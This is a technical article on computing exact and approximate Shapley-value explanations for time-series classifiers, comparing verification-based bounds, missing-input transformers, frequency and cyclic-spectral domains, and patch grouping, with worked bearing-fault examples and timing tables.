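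Morales also gives an upper bound on the attribution error caused by dropping terms. The error is at most the root-mean-square difference between the full and shortened models, multiplied by a factor that depends on the dropped terms. This factor exceeds 70 for the 20 two-valued players above when all values are equally likely and only the 211 terms are kept. The bound would then allow attribution errors of 0.7 even if the shortened model is typically within 0.01 of the original.

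Morales's practical test used clinical records of 4,795 patients and a neural network that predicts strokes. Morales kept terms with up to three players, choosing them from as many as 300 single-player terms, 4,000 pairs and 2,000 triples. Once the expansion was built, explaining each age group took one to three milliseconds, against roughly 475 to 625 seconds for KernelSHAP, a sampling method. That time excludes building the expansion, so the method saves the most time for a user who explains many predictions of one model. The two methods ranked the patients' characteristics similarly in most age groups. The records have only about ten characteristics, few enough to calculate exact values by enumeration, but Morales compared the results with another approximation instead.

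### Bounding whole groups of coalitions

Verified SHAP works on an ordinary trained network and avoids testing coalitions individually where it can prove what they contribute. It uses methods from neural network verification, which proves that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range.

The algorithm begins with all coalitions in a single group, called a branch. It lets every undecided player range between its actual and background values and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the output for every coalition in the branch. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm picks a player and splits the branch in two, with the player present in one half and absent in the other. Each half has fewer undecided players, so its bounds are usually tighter.

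Segment A of the bearing recording shows how the bounds tighten. Its marginal contributions are 0.2 to the empty coalition, 0.2 to C, 0.6 to B, and 0.7 to the coalition of B and C.

1. In a single branch, all that is certain is that each contribution lies between 0.2 and 0.7, so the Shapley value does too.
2. Splitting on B gives two branches that each carry half the total weight. Without B, both contributions are 0.2, so this half supplies exactly 0.1. With B, they lie between 0.6 and 0.7, which supplies 0.3 to 0.35. The Shapley value is now between 0.4 and 0.45.
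3. Splitting the second branch on C gives the exact value, 0.433.

The branch without B needed no further split. In a real network, the bounds are wider than the true range of contributions, so more splits are necessary. A branch with $r$ players fixed as present and $s$ players fixed in total has weight $1/\left[(s+1)\binom{s}{r}\right]$, so the algorithm does not have to list the coalitions inside it. A linear model requires no splits, but in the worst case the algorithm splits until each branch contains one coalition, which saves no computation.

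Boetius and colleagues tested the algorithm on tabular data, treating each feature as a player and using 100 background examples. They ran it on a GPU with 48 GB of memory and stopped after 600 seconds. The table gives median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means that the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Players | Exact enumeration | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
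|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | Out of memory | 17 | 25 |
| Credit default | 23 | Out of memory | 127 | 133 |
| Automobile | 25 | Out of memory | 81 | 316 |
| Steel faults | 27 | Out of memory | 37 | Not finished |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Out of memory | 49 | Not finished |
| Annealing | 38 | Out of memory | 269 | Not finished |
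| Sonar | 60 | Out of memory | 13 | Not finished |

Enumeration was faster up to 20 players. Beyond that, the SHAP library's version ran out of memory, which a program that keeps only running totals would avoid. At the speed of the 20-player run, such a program would need about 36 seconds for 22 players and 290 seconds for 25, if the networks were equally fast to run. The advantage over a well-written enumeration may therefore be small for exact values. The bounds are more important, because enumeration at that speed would take about 300,000 years for 60 players, while Verified SHAP bounded every attribution to within 10% of the output in 13 seconds.

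The algorithm's success depends on the network as well as the number of players. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 players, it failed to produce tight bounds. The networks in the table are also small, with at most three hidden layers of 64 units. On the mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to network size, but the larger networks had probably learned much the same rule as the small ones. Replacing the piecewise-linear units of one mushroom network with smoothly curved tanh units raised the time for exact values from 25 to 670 seconds. The width of the first bounds predicts the required work well, so a user can decide early whether to continue.

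In the most encouraging test for signals, Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten digit into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. Their algorithm computed exact values for all 64 patches in 34 seconds because it could prove that the output was constant across many coalitions. Absent patches were set to zero, the usual background value in such images, so many replacements probably changed little. Replacing a stretch of a vibration recording nearly always changes the input, so the same saving is less likely there.

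### Models that accept missing inputs

Another approach is to train a model that can predict with parts of its input missing. This removes the need for substitute values, but it requires a new model, so it cannot explain a classifier already in use.

SHAPformer, a forecasting model from 2026, is a transformer, a neural network whose attention weights control how much each part of the input affects the others. Setting a part's weights to zero excludes it from the calculation. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues used the model to forecast a week of hourly electricity demand from the previous week's demand, the weather and the calendar. They grouped the 2,184 input values into 13 players, one for each past day of demand and one for each of six other series, and evaluated each of the 8,192 coalitions once. With 100 background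 signals, an ordinary model would have needed about 819,000 evaluations.

SHAPformer took 0.6 seconds per explanation for electricity demand and 0.73 seconds for electricity prices, also with 13 players. Permutation sampling on a standard transformer, with all 2,184 values as separate players, took 484 seconds for demand. Grouping accounts for most of that difference, since sampling with nearly the same groups took 3.5 seconds. On artificial data with 14 players and a larger model, SHAPformer took 21.9 seconds.

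The computational burden moves to training. Each group had a 50% chance of being hidden in every training example, so the model learned to forecast from any combination of groups. Training on the demand data took 3.5 hours, compared with 16 minutes for the standard transformer. Training on the price data took about twice as long as for the standard model. Forecast error was about 1% higher for demand and 8% lower for prices.

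The attributions also have a different meaning from interventional ones. A model trained this way learns to forecast as well as it can from whichever inputs are present, so related inputs can substitute for one another and share the credit, much as they do under conditional replacement. Hertel and colleagues consider this an advantage because the explanation reflects relationships in the data. They also use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that first treats the seven days of past demand as one block and then divides the block's share among the days. The values are exact for one trained model, but a group's share of total importance typically varied by one to two percentage points across five training runs.

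ShapTST goes further by explaining a prediction without evaluating coalitions. *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives a transformer a second output, which estimates an attribution for every channel at every time step. During training, the program hides random time steps, channels and individual values by setting them to zero, and the second output learns to match the resulting changes in the prediction. The method has no fixed limit on the number of players, although the published examples merge every four neighbouring time points into one. Its explanations took between a fifth and a third as long as those of TimeSHAP, a sampling method for time series.

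These attributions are estimates. ShapTST makes them add up to the correct total by spreading whatever is missing evenly over all the input values, which guarantees the sum but not the individual attributions. Cheng and colleagues found that ShapTST's explanations scored about as well as TimeSHAP's on a measure of faithfulness to the model. They did not compare the attributions with exact Shapley values, so the size of the errors is unknown.

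## Choosing the domain in which to explain the signal

Without an exact shortcut, the amount of computation depends on the number of players. Dividing a recording into frequencies or other components instead of stretches of time changes both that number and what can be learned from the attributions.

### Why time points can say little

Each time a rolling element passes the damaged spot in a bearing, the impact makes the machine ring briefly. The signs of the fault are the rate at which the impacts recur and the frequency at which the machine rings. Attributions to individual samples can at best show when the impacts happened. In *CS-SHAP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Shapley values for the samples of simulated recordings were high at certain impacts but revealed nothing useful about the fault.

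Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, show the problem with a network they built by hand. Its inputs are plain oscillations, at around 1 Hz in one class and around 4 Hz in the other. The network has one filter that passes only frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes only those above, and it measures how much of the signal gets through each. Attributions to time points rose and fell along the wave without revealing this rule, whereas attributions to frequencies were entirely on the 1 Hz or 4 Hz component.

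Kechris and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank signal to the actual one. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values share a weakness when they are computed for individual samples. If the recording had started a moment later, every peak would fall on a different sample and the attributions would move with the peaks, even though the frequency and the class would be the same.

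Kechris and colleagues tested attributions on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the 3% of frequency components with the highest attributions changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. Part of the gap is probably because a pulse signal concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, so 3% of them can carry most of the signal.

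Some evidence does occur at a specific time. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) describes a sleep stage with two markers in brain recordings: K-complexes, which are mainly localised in time, and sleep spindles, which are oscillations at 12–14 Hz. Attributions to frequencies can identify the spindles but cannot show when a K-complex occurred.

### Attribution through an inverse transform

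A model trained on samples cannot run on a spectrum. The solution is to place an inverse transform in front of the model, so that the combination accepts a spectrum, rebuilds the signal and passes it on. Transforming a signal and then inverting the transform returns the same signal, so the combination is functionally the same model, as *Explanation Space* (2024) points out. Any attribution method can then use the transformed parts as its inputs. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to Shapley values, and for frequencies the steps are:

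1. Transform the recording and every background signal. The Fourier transform gives each frequency a power, which measures its strength, and a phase, which fixes where in its cycle the oscillation starts.
2. Treat the power at each frequency as a player and store the phases, because power alone is not enough to rebuild the signal.
3. For each coalition, keep the recording's power at the frequencies that are present and insert a background signal's power at the others.
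4. Combine the powers with the phases and invert the transform. The result is an ordinary series of samples.
5. Run the unchanged model on this series, do the same with the other background signals and average the outputs.

If $M$ is the model, $z$ the powers, $r$ the stored phases and $\mathcal{Z}^{-1}$ the inverse transform, the combined model is

$$\tilde M(z,r)=M\left(\mathcal{Z}^{-1}(z,r)\right)$$

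The phases are also an input to this combined model, so they need an attribution. Chen and colleagues treat the whole set of phases as one extra player. When that player is absent, all the phases come from the background signal, so the empty coalition is a complete background signal. The attributions of the powers and the phases together add up to the usual difference. A plot of only the frequency attributions leaves out the phases' share.

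Keeping the recording's own phases in every coalition would remove the extra player, but the empty coalition would then combine background powers with the recording's phases. Its value would no longer be the average output on real background signals, so the total to divide among the players would change. Another option is to swap the power and phase of each frequency together, which also removes the separate phase player. Each altered signal is then a sum of oscillations taken from two real recordings. Kechris and colleagues similarly give each frequency a single attribution that covers both its strength and its phase.

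### A simulated machine with known faults

To test explanations in different domains, Chen and colleagues simulated a machine whose faults they could specify exactly. Each recording has 2,000 samples taken at 10 kHz, so it lasts 0.2 seconds. It contains two trains of impacts, each of the form

$$c(t)=\sum_k e^{-\beta(t-k/f_m)}\sin\left(2\pi f_c\left(t-\frac{k}{f_m}\right)+\phi\right)$$

Here $f_m$ is the *modulation frequency*, the number of impacts per second, and $f_c$ is the *carrier frequency*, the frequency at which the machine rings after each impact. The damping $\beta$ is 0.04 and the phase $\phi$ is random. The simulation scales the trains by a random factor between 0.8 and 1 and adds random noise with the same power as the signal.

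| Component | Classes that contain it | Carrier frequency | Modulation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Healthy, Fault 1, Fault 2 | 1.5 kHz | 50 Hz |
| CH | Healthy | Random, 1–4 kHz | Random, 20–200 Hz |
| C1 | Fault 1 | 2.5 kHz | 100 Hz |
| C2 | Fault 2 | 3.5 kHz | 125 Hz |

Each class has 5,000 recordings, with 70% used for training and 30% for testing. The classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the signal. It has eight convolutional layers, with 8 filters in the first and 1,024 in the last, followed by three fully connected layers. After 20 passes through the training data, it classified 99.98% of the test recordings correctly, or about one mistake in 4,500.

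A good explanation of a Fault 2 prediction should credit C2. It should also credit the absence of C1, because keeping the recording's low power at 2.5 kHz prevents Fault 1 background signals from adding evidence for that fault. C0 should receive no credit because it occurs in every class.

These expectations are based on how the simulation generates the data, and the network may have learned something slightly different. For instance, it might identify faults by carrier frequency alone and ignore the rate of the impacts. The expectation for C0 is also a weak test, because every background signal contains C0. Replacing C0 with its counterpart from a background signal therefore changes little, and its attribution would be close to zero even if the network relied on it.

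### Four domains and their players

**The frequency domain** shows how much power the whole recording has at each frequency:

$$X(f)=\int x(t)\,e^{-j2\pi ft}\,dt,\qquad z(f)=|X(f)|^2$$

A 0.2-second recording gives 1,001 frequency bins, one every 5 Hz from 0 to 5 kHz. Carrier frequencies appear clearly, but the modulation frequency appears only as small side peaks around the carrier, which noise often hides.

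**The envelope domain** represents the signal by its envelope, a curve that follows the height of the vibration, rising at each impact and falling as the ringing dies away. The envelope's spectrum has peaks at the modulation frequency and its multiples. These peaks show how often the impacts recur, but not the frequency at which the machine rings.

**The time-frequency domain** is the familiar spectrogram. A short window $w$ moves along the recording, and the transform calculates a separate spectrum at each position $t$:

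$$Z(f,t)=\int x(\tau)\,w(\tau-t)\,e^{-j2\pi f\tau}\,d\tau,\qquad z(f,t)=|Z(f,t)|^2$$

Each pixel of a time-frequency image holds the power at one frequency around one moment, so an impact appears as a brief burst of power at the carrier frequency.

**The cyclic-spectral domain** shows the carrier and modulation frequencies together. Each row of a spectrogram shows how the power at one frequency changes over time, and a second Fourier transform along the row finds how often that power rises and falls. C2 therefore appears at 3.5 kHz on the carrier axis and 125 Hz on the modulation axis. A steady tone appears at 0 Hz on the modulation axis because its power does not change.

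For the simulated recordings, the numbers of players are:

| Domain | Bins or pixels | Stored players | Total players | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 10⁶⁰² |
| Frequency | 1,001 | 1 | 1,002 | 10³⁰² |
| Envelope | 120 | 4 | 124 | 10³⁷ |
| Time-frequency | 26 × 205 = 5,330 | 1 | 5,331 | 10¹⁶⁰⁵ |
| Cyclic-spectral | 26 × 103 = 2,678 | 2 | 2,680 | 10⁸⁰⁷ |

A transform can thus lower or raise the number of players. The frequency domain has half as many as the time domain because all the phases share one player. The envelope domain has the fewest, largely because only low frequencies get separate players. With bins 5 Hz apart, 120 of them reach about 600 Hz, whereas a complete envelope spectrum would also have 1,001. The rest of that spectrum is probably one of the four stored players, along with the ringing inside the envelope, the envelope's average height and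 the phases of its spectrum. Even the envelope domain has far too many players for exact enumeration, which would take more than $10^{23}$ years for 124 players at one million evaluations a second.

The extra pixels of the cyclic-spectral domain are useful when faults resemble one another. In *CS-SHAP*, Chen and colleagues also explained a network that classifies real bearing recordings. Inner-ring and ball faults both made the machine resonate at around 3.3–3.5 kHz, and the frequency-domain explanation gave that region a mixture of positive and negative values. The cyclic-spectral explanation separated the two faults by their modulation frequencies. An outer-ring fault produced two components with the same modulation frequency, 108 Hz, which the envelope domain could not separate. The cyclic-spectral values showed that the component at 3.4 kHz contributed more than the one at 2.87 kHz.

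Chen and colleagues call the mixed values in the frequency domain an error, which may be too harsh. A frequency bin can contain evidence for one fault and against another, and its attribution is only the net effect. They also judge by comparing plots with the expected fault frequencies, and they acknowledge that this validation depends on human judgement.

No domain suits every task. Kechris and colleagues tested several domains on recordings of spoken digits. The time-frequency domain gave the most faithful explanations of a network that identifies the speaker's gender, while a different transform did best for a network that identifies the digit. They warn that a poorly chosen domain can produce clean-looking but misleading explanations.

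### Time resolution, frequency resolution and overlap

The two-dimensional domains need a window length, and no length gives fine detail in both time and frequency. A window of $W$ samples at a sampling rate of $f_s$ lasts $W/f_s$ seconds and separates frequencies about $f_s/W$ apart. Halving the window locates events twice as precisely but doubles the spacing between frequencies.

The 26 rows of Chen and colleagues' spectrogram match a window of 50 samples, which produces 50/2 + 1 frequencies. Such a window would last 5 milliseconds and separate frequencies 200 Hz apart. This suits the simulated faults, because their carrier frequencies are 1,000 Hz apart and the impacts of C2 come every 8 milliseconds, so successive impacts stay separate. A window of 200 samples would last 20 milliseconds and blur two or three of those impacts together.

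The length of the window changes the shape of the pixels but hardly affects their number. What raises the number is overlap between successive windows, as this calculation for 2,000 samples shows:

| Window | Duration | Frequency spacing | Pixels without overlap | Pixels with a step of one-fifth of a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 samples | 2 ms | 500 Hz | 11 × 100 = 1,100 | 11 × 500 = 5,500 |
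| 50 samples | 5 ms | 200 Hz | 26 × 40 = 1,040 | 26 × 200 = 5,200 |
| 200 samples | 20 ms | 50 Hz | 101 × 10 = 1,010 | 101 × 50 = 5,050 |

The 205 columns in Chen and colleagues' spectrogram correspond to a step of about ten samples, with a few extra windows at the ends. Without overlap, the time-frequency domain would have had about half as many players as the time domain. But larger steps also lower the highest repetition rate that can be represented in the cyclic-spectral domain. Steps of 5 milliseconds give 200 columns a second, which limits modulation frequencies to 100 Hz, too low for C2. The cyclic-spectral domain has about half as many columns as the spectrogram because the second transform turns 205 power values into 103 frequencies.

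Wavelet transforms replace the fixed window with short waves of different lengths. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds. The continuous version locates high frequencies precisely in time and separates low frequencies finely, but it is highly redundant, so it would create many players. The discrete version has no redundancy and produces about as many values as there are samples, but its uneven grid is harder to read.

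### A handful of named components

C-SHAP takes the opposite approach and divides the signal into so few players that exact enumeration is easy. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, define players as concepts that a person would use to describe a curve. In their main version there are six: trend, bias (the average level), scale, variance (changes in amplitude over time), low frequency and high frequency. Together they rebuild the signal:

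$$y=y_{\text{trend}}+y_{\text{bias}}+y_{\text{scale}}\times\left(y_{\text{low}}+y_{\text{variance}}\times y_{\text{high}}\right)$$

The program extracts six components in order, first fitting a straight line for the trend and subtracting it, then taking the average of what is left, and continuing until the remainder becomes the high-frequency component. The components therefore always recombine into the original signal. Jutte and colleagues require this for any model trained on raw signals, because the coalition of all the players has to reproduce the input.

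Six players form 64 coalitions. With the 100 background signals that Jutte and colleagues use, an exact calculation takes 6,301 model evaluations, or about eight seconds at 800 evaluations a second. One of their models predicts the remaining life of a simulated aircraft engine from 100 successive pressure readings. C-SHAP ranked the trend as the most influential concept, whereas attributions to individual readings spread the same influence over the whole series, which made it hard to recognise.

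The concepts can change with the application. Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain a network that detects a missing fan or a low supply voltage from the current drawn by a small computer. That current jumps between levels, so they use five concepts: levels, peaks, scale, low frequency and high frequency. Levels had the most influence, and the network's mistakes coincided with drops in the attribution for levels. Jutte and Odyurt suspected that the 100-reading windows contained too little context. Lengthening them to 400 readings raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. The explanation was useful in practice, although trying several window lengths might have led to the same improvement.

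With so few players, each one covers a broad part of the signal. C1 and C2 in the simulated machine both ring at several kilohertz, so the high-frequency concept would probably include both, and the explanation would not distinguish the two faults. The attributions also depend on choices made in defining the concepts, such as the order of extraction and the boundary between low and high frequency. Jutte and colleagues set the thresholds and window sizes by eye and have not yet tested the explanations with users. C-SHAP is therefore better suited to slow measurements with visible trends and levels than to vibration, where the exact frequency matters.

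### Rebuilt signals unlike any in training

Mixing frequencies or other components from different recordings can produce signals unlike any in the training data, just as joining stretches of those recordings can. An impact is brief because many frequencies line up at one instant and cancel soon after. If the power at some frequencies comes from a different recording, the cancellation is incomplete and traces of oscillation remain between impacts. Changing a single frequency bin adds or removes a steady tone throughout the recording. When the player representing phase is absent, the resulting signal combines the recording's powers with the timing of another machine's impacts.

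The two-dimensional domains add further problems. Overlapping windows cover the same samples several times, so replacing some pixels usually makes a spectrogram inconsistent. The inverse transform has to blend the conflicting versions, which can partly undo the replacement. In the cyclic-spectral domain, a coalition might combine the average power of a quiet background signal with the pulsing of the actual recording. If the average is 1 and the pulsing swings by 3 in each direction, the rebuilt power falls to −2. Power can't be negative, so the program has to correct it before rebuilding a signal.

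Careful replacement reduces the problem. Chen and colleagues insert power from real signals, which is more plausible than setting it to zero. Jutte and Odyurt likewise replace concepts with real examples, because a current with no high-frequency variation would be unrealistic. Brüsch and colleagues note that removing single frequencies can create artefacts and recommend dividing the signal into bands with smooth filters. In their tests, they kept only the 10% of the spectrum that each method rated most important. For spoken digits, the network then gave the correct class an average probability of 0.91 with bands and 0.56 with single frequencies. For heartbeats and body movements, the two methods were about equal. The methods also differ in what they substitute for the missing parts, so artefacts may explain only some of the difference for spoken digits.

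A user can check for artefacts by exchanging parts between two recordings of the same class. Both contain the same evidence, so a large change in the output would suggest that the network is reacting to the exchange itself. Chen and colleagues report such a comparison for a simulated Fault 2 recording. Exchanging small groups of frequencies with other Fault 2 recordings barely changed the prediction, while exchanging them with recordings of other classes did change it. This suggests that artefacts had little effect, at least when only one group changed at a time. However, the simulated recordings' random phases and heavy noise would have taught the network to tolerate irregularities. A network trained on clean recordings from a single machine could be more sensitive.

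## What patches save and what detail they lose

When a domain has too many players for exact enumeration, a user can reduce their number by grouping neighbouring samples, frequency bins or spectrogram pixels into *patches*. Each patch is treated as one player, so its members either all keep their actual values or all take background values. The explanation then has coarser *granularity*, which is the size of the smallest part of the signal that receives its own Shapley value.

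### The patch transform

Chen and colleagues treat the grouping as a second transform, applied after the change of domain. For a series of $d$ values and patches of $k$ values each, it cuts the series into consecutive blocks:

$$\mathcal{P}(x)=(p_1,\dots,p_{d/k}),\qquad p_j=(x_{(j-1)k+1},\dots,x_{jk})$$

The inverse $\mathcal{P}^{-1}$ joins the patches end to end to recover the original series. As with the inverse Fourier transform, the program places it in front of the unchanged model so that the model takes patches as input. On a spectrogram, a patch is a rectangle of $h$ rows and $w$ columns, so $k=hw$. If $k$ does not divide $d$ evenly, the last patch is smaller.

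The number of players falls from $d$ to $d/k$, so the number of coalitions becomes

$$2^{d/k}=\left(2^d\right)^{1/k}$$

This is the $k$-th root of the original number. Patches of two samples reduce the $10^{602}$ coalitions of a 2,000-sample recording to their square root, $10^{301}$, which is still hopeless. Exact enumeration becomes practical only when the patches are large enough to leave about 20 of them. For a recording of 2,000 samples at 10 kHz, the numbers are:

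| Samples per patch | Duration of a patch | Patches | Coalitions | Coalition values for ten sampled joining orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 ms | 2,000 | 10⁶⁰² | 40,020 |
| 10 | 1 ms | 200 | 10⁶⁰ | 4,020 |
| 50 | 5 ms | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 820 |
| 100 | 10 ms | 20 | 1.05 million | 420 |
| 200 | 20 ms | 10 | 1,024 | 220 |

With 20 patches, 15 background signals and 800 evaluations a second, the exact calculation takes 5.5 hours. But each patch lasts 10 milliseconds, which is a full period of a fault that produces 100 impacts a second, such as Fault 1 in the simulated machine. Every patch then contains one impact and the interval before the next, so the 20 attributions would probably be similar and could not show whether the network responded to the impacts or the intervals. Two patches per period would separate the impacts from the intervals, but the exact calculation with 40 patches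 would take about 650 years at the same speed.

### Why sampling saves less

The last column of the table covers permutation sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a few joining orders instead of all of them. The program draws a random order, adds the players one at a time and records each marginal contribution. It repeats this for several orders and averages each player's contributions.

Adding $d$ players one at a time in a given order produces only $d+1$ coalitions, so for a fixed number of orders the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of players. SHAP's documentation describes a version that goes through each order forwards and backwards, which takes $2(d+1)$ coalition values per order. SHAP's older interface uses ten orders by default. ModelOriented, a collection of R packages, includes a similar method that needs $2d+1$ coalition values per order.

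Patches of size $k$ reduce the computation for sampling orders by only about a factor of $k$. Grouping 2,000 samples into 20 patches cuts the coalition values needed for ten orders from 40,020 to 420, a factor of 95. With 15 background signals and 800 evaluations a second, the time falls from about 12.5 minutes to eight seconds. Sampling orders is therefore feasible even without patches, although these timings don't show how many orders an accurate estimate needs.

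With exact enumeration, grouping samples into patches reduces computation exponentially, while the loss of detail is only linear. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes patches worthwhile, but they used permutation sampling for every SHAP result in their experiments. With sampling, patches ten times as large cut the computation to about a tenth and leave a tenth as many attributions. This may still be worthwhile, but the saving is no longer much larger than the loss.

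### Measured running times

Chen and colleagues tested five levels of patch size on the simulated machine, with level 1 the finest. For each level, the table gives the number of players and the time permutation sampling took to explain one recording.

| Level | Frequency | Envelope | Time-frequency | Cyclic-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 1,002 | 124 | 5,331 | 2,680 |
| 1 | 335; 61 s | 124; 23 s | 1,067; 784 s | 912; 657 s |
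| 2 | 168; 18 s | 60; 18 s | 534; 308 s | 457; 250 s |
| 3 | 84; 18 s | 34; 20 s | 274; 99 s | 236; 90 s |
| 4 | 43; 18 s | 19; 19 s | 148; 65 s | 128; 62 s |
| 5 | 22; 18 s | 12; 19 s | 78; 47 s | 65; 51 s |

The counts include the stored players, such as phase. The count of 60 at level 2 of the envelope domain is probably an error and should be 64, since grouping 120 bins in pairs makes 60 patches and the four stored players are added to that.

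In the two-dimensional domains, time fell roughly in proportion to the number of players. Between levels 1 and 5, the number of players in the time-frequency domain fell from 1,067 to 78, a factor of 14, and the time fell by a factor of 17. In the frequency domain, the time fell from 61 to 18 seconds at level 2 and then stayed there, even though the number of players fell from 168 to 22.

A fixed minimum number of coalition values would explain this plateau. Chen and colleagues also timed SHEP, their faster approximation, which tests about two coalitions per player. In the frequency domain, permutation sampling took about five times as long as SHEP at levels 1 and 2, as expected for five joining orders run forwards and backwards. The ratio then rose to 11, 24 and 48 at the coarser levels 3, 4 and 5. Multiplying each of these three ratios by SHEP's number of coalitions gives roughly 2,000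 coalition values, as does the same calculation for levels 4 and 5 in the other domains.

The cause of this minimum is not established. SHAP's permutation method has a setting called `max_evals`, which can be a number or "auto", but the documentation does not define "auto". The older interface's documented default of ten joining orders would not produce a plateau, because ten orders take less and less computation as the number of players falls. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a correction to how the older interface calculates `max_evals`, released in May 2026, more than a year after the experiment. The correction shows that the calculation contained an error, but not that the error caused the plateau.

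If the program spent the extra evaluations on more joining orders, the coarse explanations were both faster and more accurate than the fine ones. A user who wants the full saving can set the number of orders explicitly and count the model evaluations in a trial run.

### What a patch's value means

A patch's value is not generally the sum of the values its samples would have received. In the bearing recording, suppose the engineer merges segments B and C into one patch. Only four of the eight coalitions remain:

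| Coalition | none | A | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The patch adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins after A, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.350. Valued separately, B and C get 0.333 and 0.033, which sum to 0.367. The value of A also changes, from 0.433 to 0.450, although the engineer did nothing to segment A.

The interaction terms explain the difference:

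1. The value of any coalition is the sum of the interaction terms whose members are all present, including the starting term for the empty coalition.
2. In a coalition made of whole patches, a term counts only if every patch that contains one of its members is present.
3. All the terms that touch the same set of patches therefore appear together, and they act as a single interaction term among those patches.
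4. The Shapley value splits this combined term equally among the patches.

If $w(S)$ is the interaction term for a set of samples $S$, and $m(S)$ is the number of patches it touches, the value of patch $P$ is

$$\phi_P=\sum_{S\text{ touching }P}\frac{w(S)}{m(S)}$$

Adding up the values of the individual samples in $P$ gives

$$\sum_{i\in P}\phi_i=\sum_{S\text{ touching }P}w(S)\,\frac{|S\cap P|}{|S|}$$

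Here $|S\cap P|$ is the number of the term's members that lie in $P$. The first formula divides each term equally among the patches it touches, while the second divides it in proportion to the number of samples in each patch. For the merged segments, the shares are:

| Interaction term | Size | Share of patch BC | Shares of B and C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
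| AB | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ABC | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| **Total** | **0.8** | **0.350** | **0.367** |

The whole difference comes from the term for all three segments. As separate players, B and C each receive a third of it, but as one patch they receive half of it together.

The difference can be much larger. If a term involves 30 samples in one patch and 10 in the next, patch-level attribution gives each patch half of the term, while summing the sample values gives them three-quarters and one-quarter. For a term with $s$ samples across two patches, a patch's share under the two methods can differ by up to $1/2-1/s$ of the term, which is nearly half when $s$ is large.

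### When the two values agree

The two formulas agree for every patch if no interaction term involves more than two samples. There are only three cases to check:

- **A term with one sample** touches one patch, which receives the whole term under both formulas.
- **A term with two samples in the same patch** also touches only one patch, which again receives the whole term.
- **A term with two samples in different patches** touches two patches. Each contains one of the two samples, so each receives half under both formulas.

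Larger terms also agree if they lie within a single patch or have the same number of samples in every patch they touch. A network that detects an impact from the shape of several dozen samples will probably have many larger terms that meet neither condition.

The groupShapley method of Jullum and colleagues uses the subset form of the Shapley formula with groups as the players, so $d$ and $|S|$ count groups rather than samples. Patch values are therefore exact Shapley values for the patches and have all four of Shapley's properties.

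Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' individual values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. The first condition means that no interaction term crosses a patch boundary, although the proof for pairs allows two-member terms to do so. The second condition is unnecessary with interventional replacement, which already breaks any dependence between the groups.

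Jullum and colleagues also compared the two kinds of value in simulations with ten features, divided into three or five groups. They began with a linear model and added products of two features from different groups. When the features were independent, these products did not widen the gap between the two values, as expected from the proof for pairs. The gap grew with the correlation between features and was generally larger with three groups than with five.

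Correlation has this effect because Jullum and colleagues use conditional replacement. The information one feature gives about the rest then depends on which others are already known, so even a linear model can have interaction terms involving three or more features.

One result from Jullum and colleagues conflicts with the proof. A model made of cosines and terms such as $ab^2$, with $a$ and $b$ in different groups, showed a large gap even for independent features. The exact gap is zero because each term involves at most two features. Sampling error may be responsible, since they estimated each coalition value from 1,000 random draws. But a model with the same kind of terms inside groups showed no comparable gap, so the cause remains unclear.

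Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed values, which take longer to calculate and do not generally equal the Shapley values of the groups. For long signals, calculating the exact sum is infeasible anyway because it requires a value for every sample. One advantage of summed values is that regrouping never changes them. Segment A would keep its 0.433 however the engineer grouped B and C. Patch values depend on the grouping, so anyone comparing recordings should divide them all the same way.

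### Components that merge

How much detail a patch hides depends on its width compared with the distance between the features of interest. The five levels on the simulated machine correspond to these approximate widths:

| Level | Frequency | Envelope | Time-frequency | Cyclic-spectral (carrier × modulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 Hz | 5 Hz | 200 Hz × 5 ms | 200 Hz × 15 Hz |
| 2 | 30 Hz | 10 Hz | 400 Hz × 5 ms | 400 Hz × 15 Hz |
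| 3 | 60 Hz | 20 Hz | 400 Hz × 10 ms | 400 Hz × 30 Hz |
| 4 | 120 Hz | 40 Hz | 400 Hz × 20 ms | 800 Hz × 30 Hz |
| 5 | 240 Hz | 80 Hz | 800 Hz × 20 ms | 800 Hz × 60 Hz |

Chen and colleagues examined the Fault 2 score of a Fault 2 recording, where they expected one contribution from the presence of C2 and another from the absence of C1. They found that the two were easy to tell apart at level 1 and still distinguishable at level 3, but not at level 5.

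The patch widths suggest that the reasons differ between domains. In the envelope domain, C1 and C2 repeat at 100 Hz and 125 Hz. If the patches start at 0 Hz, a level 5 patch runs from 80 to 160 Hz and contains both, so no plot of the result could separate them. At level 4 they are in different patches, but only because a boundary happens to fall at 120 Hz.

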